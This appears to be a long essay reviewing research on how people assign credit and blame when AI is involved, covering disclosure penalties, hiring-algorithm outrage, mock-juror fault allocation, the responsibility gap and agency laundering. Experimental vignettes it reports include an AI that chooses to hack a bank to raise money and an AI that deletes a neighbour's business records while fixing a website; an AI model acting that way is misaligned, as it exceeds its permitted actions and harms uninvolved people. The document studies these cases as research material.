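A programming error spoiled the comparison with handwriting in Singapore, the fourth country.

When Robin used a standard model, participants in all three countries gave Robin less credit but not significantly less blame. British participants actually blamed Robin more. One American wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." The results show that people don't accept AI as an excuse for carelessness. But Robin only skimmed the post in every version, so the experiment didn't test how people would judge a careful user whose AI made a mistake that was hard to spot.

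Robin got nearly as much credit for using the personalised model as for writing by hand. Some participants explained that the post drew on Robin's own ideas and past work. A firm might similarly get more credit for a system trained on its employees' work than for one bought off the shelf, though none of these experiments tested that.

### The penalty for admitting it

Robin's readers knew about the AI because the researchers told them. Outside experiments, users can often decide whether to mention it, and many have good reason not to. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarises thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. This held even when the AI had only proofread the work. PsyPost's *People who use AI may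 pay a social price* reports that Reif and colleagues (2025) found that people judged employees who used generative AI to be lazier and less competent than those who used other tools or sources of help.

Some people will even pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) had one group count small pictures, such as frogs hidden among broccoli, for a bonus of up to £1. Some of this group could look up a language model's answers. A second group of 491 people in Britain could then spend their own money to destroy the bonuses of people who had answered everything correctly. Destroying a full bonus cost them 20p and gained them nothing.

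On average, participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of a person who had no access to the model, and 36% if the person had used it for all five tasks. Responses in the second case varied widely, and half of the participants destroyed no more than 20%. The task also matters. A count of cartoon frogs is of no use to anyone, so the bonus essentially paid for effort, which the AI users had skipped. A firm's customers usually want the product and may not care how hard anyone worked on it.

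The penalty seems to depend on how familiar the judges are with AI. Gai and colleagues found that engineers at a large Chinese technology company rated peers who used AI 9% less competent, according to a summary by Butler and colleagues. The penalty came entirely from engineers who had not adopted AI themselves. Butler and colleagues asked 447 Microsoft engineers, almost all of whom used AI to write code, to review four pieces of code. Labels showed whether each author was junior or senior and whether the author had used AI. The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author, but labeling the author as senior improved both.

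The engineers may have overlooked some of the AI labels, since the researchers did not check whether each person noticed them. Most of the researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. But the sample was large enough to detect a penalty as big as the one in the Chinese company, so the difference between the two workplaces is probably real. Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to persist as AI spreads, but the results from programmers suggest it could fade, at least among people who use AI for the same work.

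Credit also depends on how much of the work the AI did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) examines AI systems that assess scientific papers. None penalised papers whose authors disclosed AI assistance, some penalised papers in which an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all penalised papers that AI had produced entirely. These reviewers aren't people, but the pattern matches the bonus experiment, where participants destroyed more money with each extra task the AI had done.

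Writers are less likely to acknowledge help from an AI than from a human collaborator. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) attributes this partly to fear that their work will seem less original and credible. Some respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would tell colleagues about their AI use but not clients. Others were willing to disclose it if they could explain how little the AI had done, because they worried that a label alone would suggest they had done no work.

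Denying AI use does not always help. Niszczota and Grützner's participants were mildly suspicious of such denials, destroying slightly more of the bonus when a person claimed not to have used the model (11.5%) than when they could see that the person had not (9.7%). The experiment did not let anyone stay silent about their AI use, which is probably how most people would conceal it.

### What a firm gains by revealing or hiding its AI

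Many firms' results come from people and software working together, so a firm has some choice about which to emphasize. Bigman's figures suggest that a company would get more credit for a good record on hiring women if it thanked its recruiters, and less blame for discrimination if it pointed to its algorithm. Either account could be truthful, because "our recruiters, with the help of software" and "our software, with some human checks" can describe the same process.

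With its own customers, a firm has more reason to credit a person for good outcomes than to blame an algorithm for bad ones. A bank gains goodwill if a person appears to have approved a loan, but gains little by telling a rejected applicant that a computer refused it. If an algorithm approves the loan, giving it a human name and face may recover some of the lost goodwill without hiding that it is an algorithm. This might not make people angrier when something goes wrong, since the human-like hiring algorithm in Bigman's seventh study caused no more outrage than the mathematical one. The experiments on goodwill and outrage measured quite different reactions, though, so the two effects still need to be tested together.

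A company that thanked its recruiters for an algorithm's work could, if the truth came out, end up worse off than if it had credited the algorithm from the start. Bigman's experiment leaves out this risk of selective credit, because its participants learned about the algorithm from outside audits and had no reason to doubt what they read.

The discount also weakens the reward for using AI to do good. Suppose a company could hire more women either by retraining its recruiters or by installing a fairer screening tool. If both worked equally well, the tool would bring the company less praise and more criticism. A company that cares mainly about its reputation might choose the training, or install the tool quietly. But the tool would still bring more praise than criticism, and a company that wants good engineers has reasons to install it whatever the public thinks. Whether the lost praise outweighs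 the reduced blame depends on how often the AI does good and how often it does harm.

Many firms openly discuss their use of AI. According to The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit (and the Blame)* (2026), 331 companies, or 65%, mentioned AI on their fourth-quarter earnings calls, compared with a five-year average of 149. Target and Home Depot have advertised AI shopping tools, and Bank of America credits AI with record digital activity among its clients. Some companies exaggerate how much AI they use, a practice known as AI washing, and some attribute their layoffs to AI.

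The credit discount would predict the reverse if every audience judged a firm as Bigman's participants did. But investors care whether a company will make money, so software that does the work of ten recruiters is good news for them even if nobody deserves moral praise for it. Michael Ni, an analyst quoted by The Daily Upside, says that chief executives have to show investors they are not falling behind. Shares in several legal and financial services companies fell in February 2026 after AI companies released products that might compete with them. That suggests investors mark down companies that AI threatens, but it is weaker evidence that they reward companies for talking about AI. The count of earnings calls shows what executives think investors want to hear.

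Shoppers can also welcome AI as a feature. A customer who asks a gift finder for ideas wants good suggestions and is not being judged on personal merit, unlike someone applying for a loan. The evidence that shoppers reward AI is thin, because The Daily Upside lists what companies have launched and what they say about it, not whether customers thought better of them. Still, a bank could sensibly boast to shareholders that AI handles its loan applications while having a named employee congratulate each successful applicant, although applicants can read what it tells shareholders.

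## Where the blame goes: company, developer, user or victim

A firm gains little from weaker blame for its AI if people blame the firm more to make up for it. The second premise is that this doesn't fully happen, and that some of the missing blame goes to somebody else or disappears. Some experiments test this by asking people to judge only the company, while others ask them to judge everyone involved.

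### Outrage at the hiring firm

In their third study, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at the hiring firm rather than at the discrimination. They expected people to dislike the use of an algorithm whatever it did, so they measured outrage twice. The 458 people in the analysis first read that either an algorithm or a human resources specialist screened the firm's applicants, and rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at its hiring practices. They then learned that the screening had systematically marked women down, and gave the same ratings again.

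| Outrage at the firm (0–100) | Firm with the algorithm | Firm with the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| After learning of it | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Increase | 40.9 | 48.7 |

News of the discrimination raised outrage by about 8 points less when an algorithm was responsible. That difference is statistically significant, and the weaker suspicion of prejudice accounted for more than half of it. But a firm faces all of the public's outrage, including whatever people felt before the news. Total outrage was 4 points higher for the firm with the algorithm, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A rough calculation from the spread of the answers puts the true figure between 1.5 points lower and 10 points higher. If this study is right, using an algorithm spares the firm almost no outrage.

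There are two reasons for caution. Bigman and colleagues suspect that the first rating anchored the second, so people who had already objected to the algorithm kept their later ratings high. The meaning of the question may also have shifted from whether an algorithm should screen applicants to whether the firm had treated women badly. News readers usually learn about a biased tool and its bias at the same time. Participants in the fourth study did too, and they condemned the company with the algorithm slightly less. However, that study measured blame and punishment as well as anger, and its side-by-side comparison may have increased the difference.

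The gap was much larger in the eighth study. In it, 225 men read about the biased screening and then learned that women the firm had rejected were suing it under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main American law against discrimination at work. The lawsuit alleged intentional discrimination, and participants read that the women would have to show intentional prejudice. On a scale from 0 to 100, the men rated the firm's liability at 49 when an algorithm had screened the applicants and 67 when a specialist had.

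Most of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from the different questions participants answered. A person can be angry at a firm's hiring practices for any reason, including that it lets a machine judge people. Participants in the third study found screening by the algorithm less acceptable than screening by the specialist (57 against 73), which helped cancel out the firm's advantage. In the lawsuit, only intent mattered, and blaming an algorithm removes the most obvious evidence of it. The lower suspicion of prejudice explained about three quarters of the gap in liability.

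Bigman and colleagues recruited only men for the lawsuit study because they wanted the views of people the discrimination had not affected. In their British sample, only men clearly went easier on the algorithm, so a jury that included women might show a smaller gap.

A firm can therefore expect its algorithm to protect it more against the charge that it meant to discriminate than against the charge that it hires people badly. Jurors also do not necessarily start out sympathetic to companies. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of *Business on Trial* (2000), Hans found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, but were also suspicious of injured people who sued.

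*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found that consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm's error caused harm than when a person's error did. They reacted more harshly to an algorithm's error if the algorithm seemed human-like, learned from data or did a task that called for subjective judgement. A hiring tool usually has at least the last two of these features, so consumers may be less forgiving of its errors than of, say, a pricing formula's.

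### Dividing responsibility with a human-like AI

A company might also be blamed less if people blame its AI instead. Joo (2024) tested this in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* by giving each of 180 participants three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. When participants divided up the responsibility, they gave on average 40% to the AI's programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and only 8% to the AI. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022), in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise found that people blamed developers most.

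The programmer's large share may not help the company much. The programmer usually works for the company, so about three quarters of the responsibility fell on the company and its own staff.

Participants also rated how far each AI could plan, make intentional decisions and feel emotions. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, the AI's share of responsibility was 3.8 percentage points higher and the company's was 3.0 points lower. The programmer's and the government's shares did not change significantly. But people who already wanted to excuse the company might have rated its AI as having more of a mind for that reason, so Joo ran two experiments that varied the description of the AI.

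In the first experiment, some participants read about a plain AI program that decided which medical workers at a university got COVID-19 vaccines first. Others read that the program was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate seven-point scale, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less. They blamed the human-like AI more than the plain one, but they did not blame the company, the programmer or the government significantly less. Joo reports that blame for these other parties tended to rise slightly.

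The second experiment went back to having participants divide 100% of the responsibility. The 101 participants read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. They assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the company when the AI was described as "Tony", a fun-loving guitar player. The evidence is weak, because the result for the company is significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.045), which counts a difference in just one direction. On the usual two-tailed test, the p-value would be about 0.09.

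Because total responsibility was fixed, some other party's share had to fall, but it is informative that the company's fell and the programmer's did not. Joo suggests that a company's workings are opaque enough that people can doubt its role, whereas a programmer obviously built the AI. The company still always received more responsibility than the AI.

Juries often have to divide fault into percentages. Customers and journalists do not, so they can be furious at both Tony and the company. If Joo's results hold up, a human-like AI would help a firm most in settings where people must divide a fixed total of blame.

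### Who chose the crime

The bank-theft experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* show how blame shifts among the people and machines in a chain. Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame one more without blaming another less.

When an AI and its user both play a part in a crime, people mainly blame whichever one chose to commit it. In the first experiment, Henry Brown asked an AI to make money quickly, and it chose to hack a bank. The 50 participants gave the AI 78 points of blame out of 100 and Brown 45. They also thought the AI had done more to cause the theft (80 against 42) and had been better able to foresee it (68 against 38). In the second experiment, Brown ordered the hacking himself, and participants mostly blamed him.

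In the version where the AI also came up with the goal, Brown only told it about his political plans and his hope of raising money for a campaign. He still got 49 points of blame, almost the same as when he had asked for money. Perhaps participants were reluctant to let the only human in the story escape blame.

Carro and Lagnado then added the company that had developed the AI. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where he asked only for money, the developer had skipped safety tests that might have revealed the problem. A fifth experiment removed the developer and described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out.

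| Version of the story | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The same, with a reckless developer | 88 | 49 |
| Brown asked only for money | 50 | 74 |
| The same, with a careless developer | 36 | 68 |
| Brown asked only for money, AI in two parts | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) |

When the developer was careless, people blamed Brown about 13 points less, even though he behaved worse in that version, leaving the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The AI's blame hardly changed. When Brown had ordered the crime, the developer's recklessness did not reduce his blame. People apparently excuse a careless user when they learn that the developer was careless too, but not a user who ordered a crime.

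The reckless developer received 78 points of blame. Participants even thought it better able to foresee the theft than Brown, who had ordered it (81 against 71). Neither Brown nor the AI lost any blame, so blame was not diluted and the total rose by about 80 points rather than falling.

Splitting the AI in two cut Brown's blame from 50 points to 28, though his conduct was the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people divide responsibility among the parts and leave less for the human, even when the shares don't have to add up to a fixed total. A firm might similarly reduce its blame by describing its hiring system as a language model from one supplier, a ranking tool from another and a database from a third. The effect might depend on how much the AI decided, because the split did not help Brown when he had ordered the hacking.

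Like the swapped stories, these comparisons are weakened by using separate samples with different average ages. A more important weakness is that Brown is a private user of a public system, not a deployer. A company that tells an AI agent to fill its vacancies quickly gives an instruction as vague as Brown's, but people expect a company to have the staff and the duty to check what happens next.

Carro and Lagnado argue that their results count against a responsibility gap, because participants kept holding humans responsible even when the AI chose the crime. The experiments suggest that people look hard for a human to blame. But a responsibility gap arises only when no human is at fault, and in every story with a developer, the developer had plainly done something wrong. A better test would describe a developer who ran every reasonable check and a user who supervised the system carefully.

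Other research also suggests that blame for AI harm depends on what humans did. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that people blamed designers and users more when an AI's decision seemed more unfair or harmful, while blame for the AI itself hardly changed. Nguyen and colleagues summarise another study by Lima and colleagues, in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

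An older experiment by Shank and DeSanti (2018) points the other way. According to Nguyen and colleagues, participants who read about a publicised AI failure as a moral violation judged the AI's conduct more wrong, but not the conduct of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. The experiment measured judgements of wrongness, which often differ from judgements of blame. Even so, it suggests that public anger at an AI does not automatically extend to the firm.

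### Employees who work beside an AI

Many firms keep an employee involved in an AI's decisions, either to monitor it or to act on its advice. Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019) compared these arrangements in *When Are Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?*, using four stories drawn from real cases. People found less fault with a human who monitored an AI than with one who decided alone or received an AI's recommendation. They faulted the AI about as much however it shared the decision with humans.

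If the same holds in hiring, a recruiter who only oversees a screening tool would get less blame than one who reads the tool's star ratings and then decides. The AI would not necessarily get more blame in turn, and the study did not settle whether the firm would.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger for employees. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The car-crash experiments by Awad and colleagues partly fit this idea, since participants blamed a human driver more than a machine when both had failed.

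Elish and Shank's group may both be right. Participants in an experiment all get the same neutral story, but after a real accident the organisation can often influence which facts come out first. It can announce that an employee ignored a warning without mentioning how many false warnings came before it.

Blaming an employee, such as a recruiter, may satisfy reporters and customers, especially if the firm dismisses the person. But it does little to reduce the firm's liability in court, because vicarious liability generally makes employers responsible for wrongs their employees commit at work. Shifting fault to an outsider, such as a customer who typed the wrong instruction into a chatbot, reduces the firm's liability much more.

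### Mock jurors and an AI that cannot pay

Nguyen and colleagues studied whom people blame for harm caused by an AI when the law does not let them blame the AI itself. They recruited 199 American adults with university degrees as mock jurors and taught them a simplified legal definition of fault. A party was at fault only if it had acted without reasonable care, the harm would have been unlikely without that act, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.

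Each juror judged two of four civil cases, all with losses of $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping:** a fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools, and a scammer used one of the recordings to convince her husband that kidnappers had taken her.
- **Weight-loss plan:** a man passed on an AI's diet plan, along with his own advice to fast, to a friend who ignored the AI's warning about kidney disease.
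- **Leaked manuscript:** an editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduced long passages for strangers.
- **Data loss:** a restaurant owner asked an AI to fix his slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from the server they shared.

In every case, the company that deployed the AI had also developed it.

The experiment had three phases. In the first, jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In the second, they learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law turns percentages into money and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each defendant might owe.

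Nguyen and colleagues first checked whether the path model predicts how people assign legal fault. It did well at ranking the parties. In the second phase, among parties that had unintentionally helped to cause the harm, the one with more duty and ability to prevent it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. The model was much worse at predicting amounts. Parties with the same duty and ability got shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time.

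In the first phase, 36% of the jurors assigned the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. They blamed it much more often in the manuscript and data cases (40% and 37% of the time) than in the kidnapping and diet cases (16% and 10%). The researchers had written the last two cases so that the company's system did not demonstrably cause the harm.

Some jurors treated the AI almost as a separate wrongdoer. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the records and gave its company none, reasoning that the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

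Jurors who saw more mind in the AI systems they use every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in these cases. This seems to conflict with Joo, but Joo asked how much mind people saw in the AI in the story. Someone who thinks their own chatbot is a mindless tool might still see some mind in an AI that deletes files without asking.

### Measuring blame leakage

Blame leakage occurs when people first blame an AI and then, once they learn that it cannot bear fault, shift that blame to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. To measure it, researchers must decide where the blame should have gone, and Nguyen and colleagues use two answers.

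The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take on the AI's whole share. Let V₁ and U₁ be the victim's and user's percentages in the first phase, and V₂ and U₂ their percentages in the second. Then

absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁)

If the deployer absorbs everything, the victim's and user's shares stay the same and leakage is zero.

The proportional measure assumes that the three remaining parties should keep their relative shares. If the AI had *a* percent of the fault, they had 100 − *a* percent between them, so multiplying each share by 100/(100 − *a*) makes the total 100% again. Leakage is whatever the victim and user receive beyond that:

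proportional leakage = (V₂ − 100V₁/(100 − *a*)) + (U₂ − 100U₁/(100 − *a*))

Three jurors in the manuscript case each initially assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor who used the chatbot and 15% to the AI. Their proportional benchmark is therefore 10/85 (11.8%) for the author, 40/85 (47.1%) for the deployer and 35/85 (41.2%) for the editor.

| Juror | Victim, second phase | Deployer, second phase | User, second phase | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
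|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0.1 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

P167 gave the AI's 15 points to the deployer, so absolute leakage was zero. Proportional leakage was negative because the deployer received 7.9 points more than its benchmark. P099 raised everyone's share by about the same factor, explaining that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". This produced 8 points of absolute leakage (2 to the author and 6 to the editor) but almost no proportional leakage.

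Juror P033 responded more strangely, shifting blame away from both the AI and the company that built and deployed it. The AI's share fell from 15% to zero and the company's from 40% to 30%, while the author gained 15 points and the editor 10. Learning that the AI could not be at fault apparently made this juror think better of the company.

These differences would change how much the author recovers. If the law deducts his share of the fault from his $100,000 loss, he can recover $90,000 under P167's division, $88,000 under P099's and $75,000 under P033's. If each defendant pays only its own share and the editor has no money, he gets $55,000, $47,000 or $30,000 respectively from the company.

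Across the whole experiment, jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 case records. To exclude small changes, Nguyen and colleagues counted leakage only if the victim's or user's share exceeded its benchmark by more than one percentage point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger. The proportional count excludes two records in which the AI had received all the fault, because there were no other shares to scale up.

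| Where the blame leaked | Absolute measure (97 records) | Proportional measure (95 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
| User only | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 (73%) | 26 (27%) |

So leakage is either usual or fairly uncommon, depending on the measure, and the choice of measure is partly moral. Someone who thinks of the AI as the company's employee will favour the absolute measure, because an employer has to answer for all of an employee's fault. The absolute measure also matches the second premise, and by that measure the missing blame usually doesn't all return to the deployer.

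The proportional measure resembles the practice of many American courts, which divide a wrongdoer's share among the others according to their fault when that wrongdoer cannot pay. It also better shows which jurors have changed their minds about who is at fault. Jurors like P099 think no better of the company than before and only need the numbers to add up to 100, while those like P033 have shifted more fault to the victim or the user than the arithmetic requires.

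The absolute figure probably overstates how lenient the jurors were to companies that deserved blame. About a quarter of the 97 records come from the kidnapping and diet cases, where the company's system had not demonstrably caused the harm. Moving the AI's fault to the voice-cloning fan in the kidnapping case was arguably sensible, but the absolute measure still counts it as leakage.

The counts also don't show how much fault shifted on average, or how often jurors favoured the user or victim more strongly than the company. Some jurors clearly went the other way. One wrote, "I have given my % of the AI system's fault to its maker." Every juror learned that the AI could not bear fault, so the study had no comparison group to show how much people's answers change when they simply answer twice.

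The victims in these cases were unusually easy to blame. Nguyen and colleagues gave each of them some part in the harm to test legal rules that depend on a victim's share of the fault. The husband sent the money without calling his wife, and the shop owner ignored two emails telling him to back up his files. A woman whom a hiring tool rejects has usually done nothing comparable, so people would have much less reason to shift blame to her. They could still shift it to the recruiter or to an outside user. The firm would normally be liable for the recruiter's fault but not for the outside user's.

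### When jurors saw the money

In the third phase, a juror who wanted to help the victim could have undone the leakage. A third of the jurors learned only rules under which payments change gradually with fault. The others learned one rule with a sudden threshold, such as contributory negligence or joint and several liability. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect full compensation from any defendant at fault. The researchers favour it as a partial remedy for leakage.

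Few jurors moved across a threshold. Those who had learned a rule with a threshold did so in 10 of 258 records (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among those who had not. None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect by itself, but together they raised the chance of a result that favoured the victim by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (plausible range 0.3 to 7.6).

The jurors who did move a share across a legal threshold rarely mentioned money. One raised the company's share in the manuscript case from 10% to 51%, the point at which it would have to cover the editor's share as well. The juror's reason was that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript was safe, a detail that was not in the story. Another cut the author's share from 20% to nothing after learning that he would receive no compensation if he bore any fault. This juror explained that the author could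 not have foreseen what the editor would do.

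## Excuse, scapegoating and what a firm deserves

A firm that gets less blame because an AI did the harm has escaped accountability only if it deserved the blame it avoided. Some of the mock jurors who were lenient toward the company may have been right to be. Some philosophers go much further and argue that harm done by a learning machine can fall into a responsibility gap, where nobody is to blame. If they are right, a firm that avoids blame for such harm has not escaped accountability.

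### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets.

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and controlled what caused it.
2. A learning machine changes its own behaviour as it works, so its maker and its user cannot predict or control everything it does.
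3. The maker and the user are therefore not responsible for harm that they could not predict or control.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully hold it to account.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias supports the first premise with everyday objects. If someone burns the house down while using a candle normally, people blame the user, but if the candle explodes, they blame the manufacturer. In both cases, people blame whoever had control. Learning machines disrupt this pattern. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower makes an executive wait for half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since installation. Better engineering would not have removed the error either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

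Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He would blame the programmers if they had been negligent, but not if they had warned the army of the risk or if the aircraft had learned to make its own choices. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they order artillery fire. But the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for them. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control fully but isn't mature enough to be responsible.

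He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because somebody must be able to answer for deaths in war. This reasoning does not help a firm that wants an excuse. Employers' duties to applicants are less grave than soldiers' duties to their enemies, but a firm that sincerely believed nobody could answer for its screening tool would still have a reason not to buy it.

### What the deployer controls

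Firms choose whether to use an AI. According to Stuart and Kneer, the philosopher Leveringhaus argues that users are responsible for what an AI causes insofar as they knowingly ran the risk. The hiring firm may not control each star rating, but it does control whether software rates applicants at all. Sparrow objects that this kind of reply makes the officer entirely responsible for the machine's choice. It doesn't have to, because a firm can be to blame for running a careless risk without being as much to blame as if it had set out to mark women down.

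The firm can also be responsible without foreseeing each mistake. It cannot know which applicant the tool will misjudge, but after Amazon's experience it should know that hiring software can penalise women. Rubel, Castro and Pham argue in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* that responsibility depends on what an organisation could reasonably have found out, not only on what it knew. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

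His second premise also fits some systems better than others. He worries mainly about machines that keep learning in use. If a screening tool stops learning before the firm installs it, the firm can test it on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and expect it to treat later applicants in much the same way.

A firm, or someone in it, might also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever a military robot does. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener rejects their version in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022). He thinks people can make themselves answerable for an AI's harm, before or after it happens, but can't make themselves deserve blame or punishment. This seems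 right. A chief executive can promise to explain every rejection, but offering to take the blame would not make them guilty.

In the later *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that people can be answerable without volunteering and without being at fault. His example is a lorry driver who, by sheer bad luck, runs over a child. The driver caused the death and had a duty to guard against such accidents, so the parents are entitled to an explanation, even if it is little more than "I did my best". By this standard, many people may have to answer for one failure of an AI, including its engineers, testers and users. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap that others describe. He admits that most philosophers do not count this as real responsibility. Having many answerable people also brings back the practical problem of dilution, because each of them can point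 to the others.

Even a real responsibility gap might do little damage. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) asks whether people should always satisfy their desire to blame, or sometimes overcome it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap, and that it wouldn't necessarily be a problem if they did.

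These replies leave a much smaller gap than the original argument did. The remaining gap covers firms that tested and monitored a system properly and then met a kind of failure that nobody could reasonably have expected. The public is right to blame such a firm less than it would blame a prejudiced recruiter. Most real deployers have tested and monitored their systems less thoroughly than that. Matthias said in an interview with The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

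### The wish to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates two problems that Matthias treats as one. The first is who compensates the victim, which the law can solve by requiring someone to pay regardless of fault or by setting up an insurance fund. The second is who deserves to suffer for the harm. Danaher argues that people naturally look for a culprit to punish, and will do so more often as robots cause more harm. But robots are not fit targets for punishment, and often neither are their makers. He calls this mismatch the retribution gap.

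His evidence is that every known society punishes, that people in experiments pay to punish those who break group norms, and that they match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender seems. He also holds that culprits deserve retribution only if they intended the harm, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent, so ordinary negligence is not enough. A firm that carelessly skipped a test may therefore deserve criticism and owe compensation, yet not deserve retribution.

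Danaher does not object to robots or claim that the gap urgently needs filling. The practical danger is that angry people will blame the nearest human instead, which is how an employee becomes a moral crumple zone. But the gap may be narrower than he expects in cases like biased hiring, where the algorithmic outrage deficit means people are less angry to begin with.

### Four ways to say "the system did it"

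When a firm says that its system caused the harm, it may be offering a valid excuse. An excuse is a fact that makes the firm less blameworthy, for example that it could not have discovered the fault or that it had no way to prevent the harm.

The firm may instead be giving a true causal explanation, which only describes how the harm came about. "The tool learned from ten years of mostly male hires" could be accurate and still excuse nobody, because the firm could have compared the ratings. Rubel and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a drunken captain who wrecks a ship. The drinking explains the wreck. Whether the captain is to blame also depends on whether the captain had a duty to keep the ship safe and was capable of fulfilling it, which severe clinical anxiety might have prevented.

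The firm may be scapegoating, which Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe as shifting blame onto a less culpable or less powerful target in a way that protects more powerful people. Unlike an excuse, which removes blame the firm never deserved, scapegoating moves blame that it did deserve. A true explanation can serve either purpose, so checking that the firm's account is accurate isn't enough to tell them apart.

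Or the firm may be laundering its agency, a term that Rubel and colleagues introduced by analogy with money laundering. The hiring firm would meet their definition if all of the following were true:

1. The firm is morally responsible for how it selects applicants.
2. It gives a tool a causal role in the selection.
3. It claims or implies that the tool is neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the job.
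4. It thereby obscures how far the firm itself caused the results.
5. As a result, it fails to give an adequate account of them.

Their main example involves only people. A department chair wants to abolish a subject but fears a row, so she hands the decision to a committee she has filled with people she knows will abolish it. When colleagues complain, she says that the committee decided. Another chair expects the same result but appoints a committee because she believes in governing the department democratically. This second chair has laundered nothing, because she has to account only for appointing the committee.

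Laundering is wrong because people cannot get the real reasons for a decision, even if the decision was a good one. Scapegoating needs a target that attracts blame, but laundering can succeed without anybody blaming the tool if people stop asking the firm questions.

The definition can also distinguish between two practices of the same company. Uber's app reminded drivers when they were close to their earnings goal, and the company openly said this was to keep them driving. Rubel and colleagues don't count this as laundering. The app also told drivers when to expect higher fares, which drew in more drivers and so made the higher fares less likely. When fares then stayed normal, Uber attributed this to the market, although it had designed the system itself, and the researchers do count that as laundering.

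They accept a court's use of a risk score in sentencing Eric Loomis, because the judge gave independent reasons for the sentence. But they consider that the judge may have come up with those reasons after seeing the score, in which case the explanation would have hidden the software's influence. Firms can also hide that influence by presenting a recruiter who approves every rating as the one who decides. In the dispute over its denials of care, UnitedHealth says that human reviewers made all the decisions.

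### Three hard cases

Suppose a hospital's doctors miss 10 tumours in every 1,000 scans and its AI misses 6. The hospital was right to switch, and a patient whose tumour the AI missed can't fairly complain about the switch itself. Matthias dismisses such figures because good average performance doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. He is half right. The figure justifies using the AI, but the patient is still owed an explanation of this particular miss, as Kiener would insist. The hospital also has no excuse for misses it could easily have prevented. For instance, the AI might have a much worse record with younger patients than its average suggests, or a doctor might have caught half the misses by rechecking the scans that were difficult for the AI. If the hospital has dealt with such problems, it deserves less blame in total than it did when doctors read the scans,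 so a blame discount is accurate.

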